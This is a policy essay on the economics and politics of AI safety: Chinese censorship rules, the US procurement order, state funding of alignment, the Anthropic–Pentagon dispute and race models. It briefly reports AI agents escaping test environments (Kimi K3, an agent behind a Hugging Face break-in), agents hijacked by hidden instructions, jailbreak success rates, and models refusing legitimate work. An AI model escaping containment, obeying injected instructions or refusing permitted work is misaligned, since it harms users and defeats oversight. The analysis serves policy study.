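Developers find political behaviour hard to control precisely. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify requests, the models could distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people, but they still refused some requests that were only critical. Ball and Hackemann report that updates to the standing instructions of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, led it to make antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler. One of the updates had told Grok to be more "politically incorrect".

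A government can accept crude controls instead of slowing deployment or paying for better research. A company can block keywords, delete a forbidden answer as it appears and suspend the user who asked for it, without understanding why the model produced it. These measures also block some harmless questions, but a company that fears punishment from the CAC may prefer that to letting a forbidden answer through.

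In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* that Americans were overestimating Chinese developers. They expected China's stricter political and regulatory environment, among other disadvantages, to hold those developers back, and concluded that American regulation was unlikely to let China take the lead.

The article's low assessment of Chinese developers now looks wrong. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than a year and a half after the content rules took effect, and by September 2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese. Companies were also registering hundreds of new AI services. But the article's conclusion about American regulation may still be right, since the best closed American models remained ahead.

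China's record shows that a state can require political tests of every public AI service and still have a fast-moving industry. Chinese developers might have moved faster without the rules, but the effect of censorship is hard to isolate because they also faced a chip shortage. The registration figures show how many services passed, but not how long they waited or how many companies gave up.

China also made any delay less damaging by blocking ChatGPT from February 2023, because Chinese consumers waiting for a domestic service couldn't easily switch to the leading foreign one. In the release decision described earlier, a government that blocks foreign services can make its own developers wait with less risk that domestic users will switch to a foreign rival, although this doesn't help those developers compete abroad.

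### Which methods also make models safer

Chinese officials often use the same word, *anquan*, for political control and for protection from physical harm. It means both "safety" and "security". A draft standard on training data, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, uses it for both protecting people's lives and removing criticism of Communist Party rule. Spending on *anquan* could therefore go to either purpose.

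Some of the methods in the 2025 standard could make models safer in the ordinary sense, while others do little beyond controlling speech.

| Method | How it helps with political conformity | What it could do for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword lists | Block forbidden names and phrases | Little, because a criminal can use other words and a downloaded model doesn't need the list |
| Banks of test questions | Show whether a model gives approved answers | The political questions are no use, but companies could add dangerous requests and retest after each update |
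| Filtering of training data | Removes forbidden political writing | Could keep out narrow, dangerous knowledge if developers also removed those documents |
| Extra training on approved answers | Teaches the model to refuse political requests | Can teach it to refuse harmful requests, though people can undo this in open-weight models |
| Checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour | Could reveal that someone has tampered with the model's politics | Could reveal a trigger that makes an agent ignore its operator |

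Any safety benefit from this depends on what developers train and test for. The 31 listed risks don't specifically include help with hacking or biological weapons, or a model escaping its operator's control. Some of these dangers might fall under broad entries such as national security or content that other laws prohibit, but a company could pass with a question bank that barely covered them.

Political control may not automatically make a model safe. DeepSeek's model refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's political questions, yet Chinese hackers reportedly like DeepSeek because its safeguards against misuse are weak. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek has released several models and the two findings may concern different ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which refused most harmful requests until it was altered, shows that a developer subject to the same rules can do better.

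The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for research into how models represent ideas, how to change their behaviour precisely and how to detect hidden behaviour. A censor might well fund this research to get a model that discusses Chinese history fluently without ever straying from the official account. But China's current rules also accept keyword lists and filters outside the model, which cost less and let companies avoid the harder research.

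### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States also has a rule about the politics of language models, but it covers far fewer models. The July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* applies to those that federal agencies buy, and agencies may make exceptions for national security systems.

The order sets two conditions. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as one dogma it opposes.

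| | China's content rules | The American order |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that offer AI services to the public in China | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies |
| What it demands | Answers free of listed risks, including subversion and harm to the national image | Truthful answers and no hidden partisan judgments |
| How the government applies it | Assessment and registration before launch | Terms in the purchase contract |
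| What a company risks | Fines or closure | The contract, and the cost of removing the model |

An American company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore the order, and even a supplier can offer the public a different model. The order also recommends caution about regulating models in the private market. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality condition by disclosing material such as a model's standing instructions, so they may not have to retrain the model.

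But officials have to decide what counts as neutral, and the order labels only one political side's ideas as dogma. A purchasing rule could also affect the models the public gets, because a company may find it cheaper to sell everybody one model than to maintain a separate version for the government.

Ball and Hackemann cite the administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity as evidence that democracies also try to steer models politically. They think the American constitution would probably stop the government from ordering censorship outright, though it might protect a private owner who tilts a model towards his own views.

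The order gives the government little reason to fund research into control. A supplier could comply by editing a model's instructions and publishing them, which would do nothing to prevent a cyberattack. The order's most useful effect on research may be to increase demand for reliable ways to measure political bias.

### Whether safety research equips censors

Research done for censors may make models safer, but safety research can also make censorship more effective. Ball and Hackemann argue that people can use alignment methods for whatever purpose they choose. For example, the same training can make a model withhold bomb-making instructions or the history of a massacre.

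Standing instructions and filters are cheap and quick to change, but they leave the model's knowledge intact. Retraining a finished model costs more, and its effects last longer. Filtering the original training data costs the most and changes the model most deeply.

Durable safeguards therefore create a conflict. A government that wants to keep weapons-related virology out of open-weight models needs filtering that survives retraining, and a censor would want the same kind of filtering to remove political history. The censor's job is harder because many more documents describe major events than describe virology in detail. A user can also tell the model about a missing event in one sentence, which is much easier than supplying a laboratory method. But people who have never heard of the event won't know that anything is missing.

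In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel call all alignment censorship, which they define as any intentional suppression of content by states and corporations. They argue that the word "alignment" makes this power sound harmless and draws attention away from the companies and governments that hold it. That is a fair complaint about refusals that nobody outside a company can inspect. But they also accept that censorship isn't always objectionable, so their definition doesn't settle which limits are justified. The definition also fits some safety work badly, because keeping an agent from breaking into another company's servers restricts what the agent does, not what people can read.

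Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop. Without safeguards, they write, criminals and terrorists could use models more easily, and the danger grows as models act with less supervision. They also discuss the counterargument that governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning models altogether, as China has done with Western ones. Abandoning alignment would remove protection against misuse, and censors could still use bans and keyword lists.

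Ball and Hackemann instead want companies to disclose their methods to independent auditors. They also want standard tests that could detect suppressed information without the developer's help, and enough competition that users can choose another model. Open weights help with the last two, since researchers can examine a downloaded model and users can retrain it. But people can also retrain it to remove the refusals that protect against malware.

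A government that wants safer models can reduce the conflict by favoring research that would be of little use to a censor, such as better methods for keeping agents within their test environments. Better methods for making a model permanently forget a subject could be very useful to a censor.

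## Whether a state gains by paying for safer models

A government that pays for research into safer models can't keep the benefit to itself. If British researchers find a better way to keep AI agents inside their test environments, companies in California and Beijing can use it too, and everyone whose computers an escaped agent might have attacked is safer. (Alignment here means safety against misuse and loss of control, not agreement with a government's politics.)

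Economists call a published safety method a public good because one company's use of it leaves just as much for others, and nobody can easily exclude people who didn't pay. States tend to spend too little on public goods because each would rather let another state pay. A state that funds safer models also has the problem that criminals can switch to a foreign model with weaker safeguards.

### When a safeguard repays its cost

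In the release decision described earlier, *h* was the harm within a country if anyone can use a model of a certain kind, and *s* was the probability that a comparable foreign model appears anyway. Now suppose the country is going to release its model, and the government has to decide whether to pay for a safeguard first. Three more quantities matter:

- *e* is the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents when criminals have no less guarded model to turn to.
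- *a* is the probability that foreign developers adopt the same safeguard.
- *c* is the full cost, including the research and the safety tax, which is the capability, time or money that developers give up to make the model safer.

If no comparable foreign model appears, the safeguard prevents harm of *e·h*. If one does appear, criminals will use it instead, unless it has the same safeguard. The investment therefore pays when

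*e·h·[(1 − s) + s·a] > c*

For example, suppose *h* = 10, *e* = 0.4, *s* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.5. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Probability that foreign developers adopt the safeguard (*a*) | Harm prevented | Gain or loss after the cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 0.22 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | +0.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 | +2.5 |

If nobody abroad adopts the safeguard, the state loses by paying for it. But other countries also gain when the domestic model is safer. If three countries face the same harm, the safeguard prevents harm of 0.8 in each, or 2.4 in total, which is more than it costs. All three would be better off if each paid 0.5. Each would do better still if the other two paid for everything, so they may fail to agree.

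The formula also gives a state a reason to publish its safety methods. A state gains when foreign developers copy its safeguards, unlike a company, which usually profits by keeping a better product from competitors. In the example, raising *a* from 0 to 0.5 triples the harm prevented. Publishing a method also costs little compared with inventing it.

Foreign developers still need a reason to use the safety methods they read about. Hedlin compares sharing safety methods for open-weight models with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. The comparison works best for accidents. A Soviet reactor that failed would have harmed Soviet citizens first, so the Soviet government had its own reason to want the technology. A Chinese developer has a similar reason to stop its agents from running out of control on its customers' computers, but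 less reason to stop foreigners from using its model to steal from a bank in Greece.

### Accidents and crimes

The formula assumes that all the harm comes from people who will look for the least guarded model. That is roughly true of criminals, but some harm comes from honest users whose agents do something nobody wanted. Those users don't look for a dangerous model, so a safeguard in the domestic model protects them as long as they keep using it.

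Suppose half the harm in the example comes from accidents, and a quarter of honest users switch to the foreign model if it appears. The safeguard then prevents 0.4 in harm from crimes and 1.6 in harm from accidents, even if no foreign developer adopts it. The total of 2.0 is more than the cost of 1.5, so the state gains by paying. A government acting alone should therefore usually get a better return from research into control than from refusals, if most of its businesses use domestic models.

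Control is also the area of safety research where publication helps a rival most, because an agent that keeps to its task and respects its operator's limits is more useful to a company, a spy agency or an army. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and helped turn language models into useful assistants such as ChatGPT.

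This objection is stronger for some methods than for others. A list of virology papers to leave out of the training data gives a rival's army almost no help, and a test for hidden triggers gives it only a little. A training method that makes agents reliable for days at a time could help it a lot. In the example, publication that raises *a* from 0 to 0.5 prevents another 1.6 of harm, so it is still worthwhile if helping a rival does less harm than that. A government could publish the methods that meet this condition and share the others only with allies, though it would have to guess at both amounts of harm.

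### What Britain pays for

The clearest case of a state paying for alignment is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding, and 60 received grants averaging about £450,000.

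The projects are mostly basic research. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. A group at Stanford is trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. None of this will produce a safeguard that developers can install right away, so it's too early to estimate how much harm the money will prevent.

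Several funders share the project's costs, which is a sensible response to the public-good problem. They include Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI alone gave £5.6 million. The published total of £27 million doesn't separate the British government's contribution from the others, so it overstates what Britain spent.

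Britain has no developer to match the American leaders, so a British official can be almost certain of a comparable foreign model. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, Britain then gains from the investment only if *a* is above about 0.38. OpenAI and Anthropic's participation may therefore be worth more to Britain than their money, because they can put the results into models that British people use. But the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists no Chinese company among the funders, and criminals can download Chinese models.

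When the UK government announced the project, it also made a commercial case, saying that alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust, and help Britain keep its competitive edge. On this view, a safer model brings commercial gains as well as preventing harm, which would lower its net cost. Other countries would share the gains, though, because any company can use published research.

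In February UK AISI promised that applications for another round of the fund would open in the summer, but the project's website later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026 and that the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

In October the government announced much larger sums for AI security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by a trade association, breaks down a package of more than £415 million:

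| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a £100 million laboratory | £165 million |
| UK AISI | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million |
| First phase of a National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

About 70% of this money is for defence against biological and cyber threats. UK AISI may spend some of its £120 million on alignment research, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes the institute's job as testing the most powerful models before release.

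A government that worries about substitution has good reason to divide its money like this. A hospital with better computer security is safer whichever model the attackers use, and most of the benefit stays in Britain. Alignment research prevents harm in Britain only if developers, most of them foreign, use the results. A state that mainly considers its own return can therefore be expected to spend more on security than on alignment, even if the world would gain more from alignment research.

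### American tests and Chinese plans

The United States is better placed to gain from safeguards, because its companies make the strongest models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that the defence research agency DARPA lead a research programme on understanding, controlling and hardening AI systems, but it did not specify a budget. It also told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

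The evaluations are the more visible outcome, but they started slowly. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS complained in June that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after release. CNAS wanted them published within 72 hours of release. CAISI came closer to that in July, when it and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after the model opened to users.

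CAISI has little money for this work. Mint's September opinion column *AI oversight* puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, compared with about £66 million for UK AISI. These figures leave out the research that American companies pay for themselves, which benefits the United States without public spending. But a company has little reason to pay for a safeguard that mostly protects people who aren't its customers, so a government would most need to fund research on safeguards of that kind.

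China's government has so far mostly announced rules rather than funding. In early November 2026, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, said that China would build security measures into the development of AI and was speeding up work on new safety standards and ethical guidelines. How much harm these prevent will depend on what they test for. The existing standard for public AI services doesn't specifically list help with hacking or biological weapons.

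### Chinese developers reduce their models' hacking ability

Some Chinese companies have already begun to limit their models. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model.

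Moonshot gave the most detail when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. It said it had removed hacking-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that nobody had independently verified the results, and that the new model still did better than its predecessor.

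The reduction therefore exists only relative to the model that Moonshot could have released. A criminal who switches from the previous Kimi to this one gets a better hacking tool. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

A fall from 90.5% to 81.0% is about a tenth. If harm fell in the same proportion, which is a big assumption, *e* would be about 0.1 instead of the 0.4 in the example, and the safeguard would prevent only about 1 unit of harm even if every foreign developer adopted it. The safeguard could still be worthwhile, because filtering training data is cheap. But its effect may not last, because filtering works best when the missing material is hard to gather, and people can find a great deal of writing about hacking online. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that the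 method was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but not perfect.

Beijing's signals may have prompted these changes, but the timing doesn't prove it. The Ministry of Commerce published its draft ban on exporting certain hacking tools on 16 October, eight days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot almost certainly began removing the data before the draft came out, since it still had to train and test the model afterwards.

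Earlier pressure is a more plausible cause. Officials had been discussing limits with companies since the summer, and sources told The Straits Times that the limits might apply only to future models, which would give a company a reason to change its next one. But the sources didn't name Moonshot or Tencent among the companies in those discussions.

The companies had other reasons. Kimi K3 had broken out of a UK AISI test environment, which was bad publicity for Moonshot. A company that hopes to sell to foreign businesses may want to avoid blame for an attack, and Alibaba may have withheld its weights mainly to protect its revenue. Separating these reasons from the effect of official pressure would require internal records or a comparable Chinese company that had faced no such pressure.

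Whatever the cause, these decisions suggest that *a* is above zero, at least for hacking. Foreign developers do sometimes adopt safeguards. Moonshot's resembles the filtering that researchers from UK AISI and elsewhere had published in 2025, but nobody has shown that Moonshot got the idea from them.

But criminals need only one capable model without the safeguard. DeepSeek's models are especially popular with hackers, and DeepSeek isn't among the companies that Ding and Anderson say reduced their models' abilities. CNAS counts seven leading Chinese developers. If each independently had an 80% chance of adopting a safeguard, there would be only about a 21% chance that all seven would, which is slightly too low for the investment in the example to pay off. A Chinese law that applied to all seven could achieve more than persuading them one at a time. So an American or British government that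 pays for safeguards has an interest in Chinese regulation as well as in what Chinese engineers read.

### Whether safety sells

Developers would adopt safeguards without government help if customers preferred safer models. CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models is a partial test of this, because the security gap was very large.

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models and four from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some tests covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent do something harmful that its user never asked for. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and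 gave away their users' passwords.

DeepSeek's most secure model also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Customers may still care about security. Most of the rise probably came before CAISI published its results, so many users wouldn't have known about the models' security shortcomings. Some may only have been experimenting, and others may have added their own protections.

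The comparison also comes from an interested party, the US government, which wants people to use American models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tested models are more than a year old, and Chinese developers have released many since.

Later evidence suggests that price usually matters more than security. The Manhattan Institute concludes that Chinese models succeed largely because of their low prices. CAISI found one American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but some Chinese models now cost businesses a small fraction of what the leading American ones do.

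Customers have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect them than for safeguards that protect other people. A company whose agent gives away its passwords suffers the loss itself, so it should be willing to pay for resistance to hijacking if it can tell which models have it. The company gains almost nothing when a model refuses to help a criminal attack somebody else. It may even lose, because safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, as they did when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the break-in at their company.

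The market will therefore probably supply some protection against hijacking, but too few refusals. A government may only need to publish reliable test results quickly to address hijacking, which costs far less than paying for the safeguard. It has to require or pay for refusals and the removal of dangerous knowledge.

A government can also influence developers as a large customer. Hedlin wants federal agencies that need to adapt and run their own models to prefer secure American open-weight ones. Under his plan to fund open-weight developers, the government would pay only on delivery, so the developer would bear the risk of failure instead of the taxpayer. But a government that buys models for its own use may want fewer safeguards.

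### When the state wants fewer limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down.

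Anthropic already gave the department looser terms than it gave the public. By January 2026 those terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. The limits were contractual, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its models.

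In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the limits.

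Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. It found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models it had already delivered. It also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. But the court accepted that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked.

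Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington about a designation under a different procurement law. In April the appeals court left the designation in force while the case continued, in an order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Department of War may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), though the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

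The majority on the appeals court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use this ability to block work the department considered necessary. An army could therefore see a developer that is good at building lasting safeguards as a less reliable supplier.

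The possible penalty is also much larger than any subsidy for alignment. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, while the Alignment Project has £27 million in total for 60 research groups. Other developers will notice which limits led to Anthropic losing its contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

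The dispute concerned two uses by one customer, so it doesn't show that the American government opposes safeguards in general. The government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas while the case went on. Developers can also give officials a separate version of a model with fewer limits than the public one. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Careful arrangements like this lower the safety tax, because vetted users don't have to accept limits designed for the general public.

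Anthropic's two objections also differ in whether research could overcome them. It opposed surveillance partly because AI allows forms of it that existing laws weren't written to address, and a more reliable model wouldn't change that. But it opposed autonomous killing because Claude couldn't yet do it reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Research into control might eventually overcome that objection, so even a defence department that rejects its suppliers' limits has a reason to fund that research.

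## Slowing down when a rival may not

A government can gain time for safety research by making its own developers slow down. People who argue about slowing AI may mean delaying one release, rolling out all new models more slowly, or limiting training, and these options have very different drawbacks.

A government can delay one release by holding back a finished model for weeks or months, as Z.ai did voluntarily with GLM-5.3. Defenders gain time and the developer loses some sales. If a government slows all deployment, every new model reaches the public later or reaches fewer people, but developers can keep training. The companies' internal models then get further ahead of the public ones, so the public would face a sudden jump in capability if the policy ended. If a government slows development, developers train stronger models later or not at all.

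Delaying the release of models reduces misuse by the public, but it wouldn't have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agent responsible escaped from a test. Developing models more slowly could reduce that danger too. Of the options, though, it sets a country back the most if a rival continues, and it is the hardest for outsiders to check.

### Shared harm and the choice to race

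Suppose two states each decide whether to slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. The numbers are only illustrative.

A state gains 1 by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would get 3 if they both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people who claim that a country can't risk slowing down usually assume something like it.

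These payoffs leave out any harm that racing does to both sides, such as damage from an AI agent that spreads through computer networks in both countries. The table shows one state's payoffs when that harm is included.

| Harm from racing | Both slow down | This state races alone | Only the rival races | Both race | This state's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Race |
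| Both states lose 3 if anyone races | 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 | Do what the rival does |
| Both states lose 3 for each racer | 3 | 1 | −2 | −4 | Slow down |

If one racer is enough to cause all the harm, each state does best by matching the other. Neither gains by breaking a mutual slowdown, so it can last without enforcement, but only if each side believes the other will keep to it. With these numbers, a state should slow down if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is more than one in three.

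If each racer adds harm, a state should slow down even when its rival races, because −2 is better than −4.

Whether a state has reason to slow down while its rival races therefore depends on whether its own racing adds to the harm, as well as on the harm's size. If one racer is enough to cause all the harm, the state has no reason to slow down, even when the harm is 1,000, because the harm will happen anyway. If each racer adds its own harm, the state has reason to slow down whenever the harm it would add is above 1.

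Real dangers fall somewhere in between. Suppose each racer has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each state loses 30. One racer causes an expected loss of 3 and two cause 5.7, so slowing down is better whatever the rival does. If the chance is 90% and the loss is 3.33, one racer still causes an expected loss of 3, but two cause only 3.3, so a state that expects its rival to race should race too. For a given expected loss from one racer, the case for slowing down alone is therefore weaker when that racer is more likely to cause a disaster.

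If a rival keeps publishing language models, how much a country can reduce harm by withholding its own depends on the type of harm. Criminals need only one capable model without safeguards, so a second country that publishes a similar one may add little to the harm they can do. Accidents are more likely to add up across countries, because each country's businesses run their own agents.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as the country's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses ground. The formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries. The paper justifies this by treating defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and misaligned AI as a future one. Many leaders may think this way, but the risk of such a disaster, which the formula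 leaves out, could change their minds.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes that harm in its model of two states, which either race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. A state may lose the race and still be safe, or it may be harmed by an AI that nobody controls. The paper calculates how harmful the loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest, given the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and the uncertainty about the technology.

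### When it is dangerous to know a rival's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offered an early model of how much safety a state gives up in a race and how that depends on whether it is ahead. Treating the decision as a simple choice between racing and slowing down leaves out both factors.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

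Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s·e*. But the team wins anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the AI is now more dangerous. The two effects balance when

*s = µ/(e·n)*

Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more than risk-taking, when they are less hostile and when there are fewer of them. If the formula gives a value above 1, they take full precautions.

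Information changes this. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the next team divided by *e*, which is just enough to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
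| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Full disclosure can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capabilities don't vary much, as in the row with 56% and 42%.

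The percentages aren't forecasts for real AI, because the model has only one race and one winner, and no team can wait. But the reasoning is useful to a government that is about to disclose how advanced its models are. If the disclosure shows that two states are far apart, the leader can relax and the follower may give up, but if it shows that they are nearly level, both have a reason to cut corners. The government should therefore consider what its rival currently believes.

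*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a technology race in which two states can delay deployment. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version improves its chance of winning but carries a greater risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

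In this model, a close race is sometimes less dangerous than an uneven one. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to win by gambling, the follower holds back and the danger is lower than in a close race. If the states are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it doesn't understand, and the leader may take more risks to finish first. In that case, the danger falls if the follower catches up, because it can compete with a version it understands better.

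*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence, from a two-player race, that falling behind pushes people to choose unsafe development over safe development. Governments may behave more cautiously than the participants did, because they have advisers, laws and far more to lose.

Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding from this that outsiders should try to widen or close the gap between two powers. They suggest reducing hostility instead, which never increases the danger in their model.

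### When safety improvements lead to faster deployment

In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both states can wait or use weaker versions. If research cuts that chance below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Each deployment is then safer than it would have been without the research, but the race is more likely to end in disaster.

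Further research eventually reduces the total danger again, once the technology is so safe that states would use it anyway. Safety improvements therefore help most where states have already stopped holding back. In a very hostile race, states may already be using their most powerful technology, so making it safer reduces the danger immediately.

Something similar may have happened with Fable, which Anthropic sold to the public with safeguards that Mythos lacked. The safeguards blocked a lot, but not everything, and ordinary customers got a useful model. Without them, Anthropic might have released the model only to vetted organisations, so a fair estimate of their effect should compare the guarded public model with that restricted release.

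Autonomous weapons are a more serious case. Stafford and colleagues write that major powers have held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons partly because they fear deadly mistakes. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous killing because the model wasn't reliable enough. Research that made it somewhat more reliable could remove that objection while the weapons were still dangerous.

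A government that funds safety research should still usually publish the results. Developers in both countries already release very capable models, so making models safer would remove little restraint on most public uses. Publishing is most likely to backfire where states are holding back a technology because it is unsafe, since safety improvements could lead them to use it.

### What published weights change

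Most race models assume that each competitor has its own technology. Published weights weaken that assumption in several ways.

Publicly available models narrow the gap between leader and follower. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 accepts a 50% chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is known. If its rival downloads a model that cuts the advantage to 0.2, the leader accepts an 80% chance. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect depends on where the follower starts. A hostile race becomes more dangerous if the weights make a capable competitor of a follower with no hope of winning, but it may become safer if they bring the follower level with the leader.

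Publishing a model's weights also lets rivals measure its capability. British and American testers could measure how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack, and anyone with the hardware can now repeat such tests. A rival learns only the developer's minimum capability this way, because the developer may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Once its companies publish weights, a government can't rely on secrecy to avoid alarming its rival.

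Published weights pose the greatest difficulty for an agreement between two states because they give third parties a model that neither state controls. In *Racing to the Precipice*, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0% to 60% when no team knows any team's capability, and from 42% to 67% when every team knows every team's capability (with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2). These figures exaggerate the effect of publishing weights, since most people who download a model cannot compete for the lead. But some companies in other countries can build on the weights, and criminals can use them unmodified.

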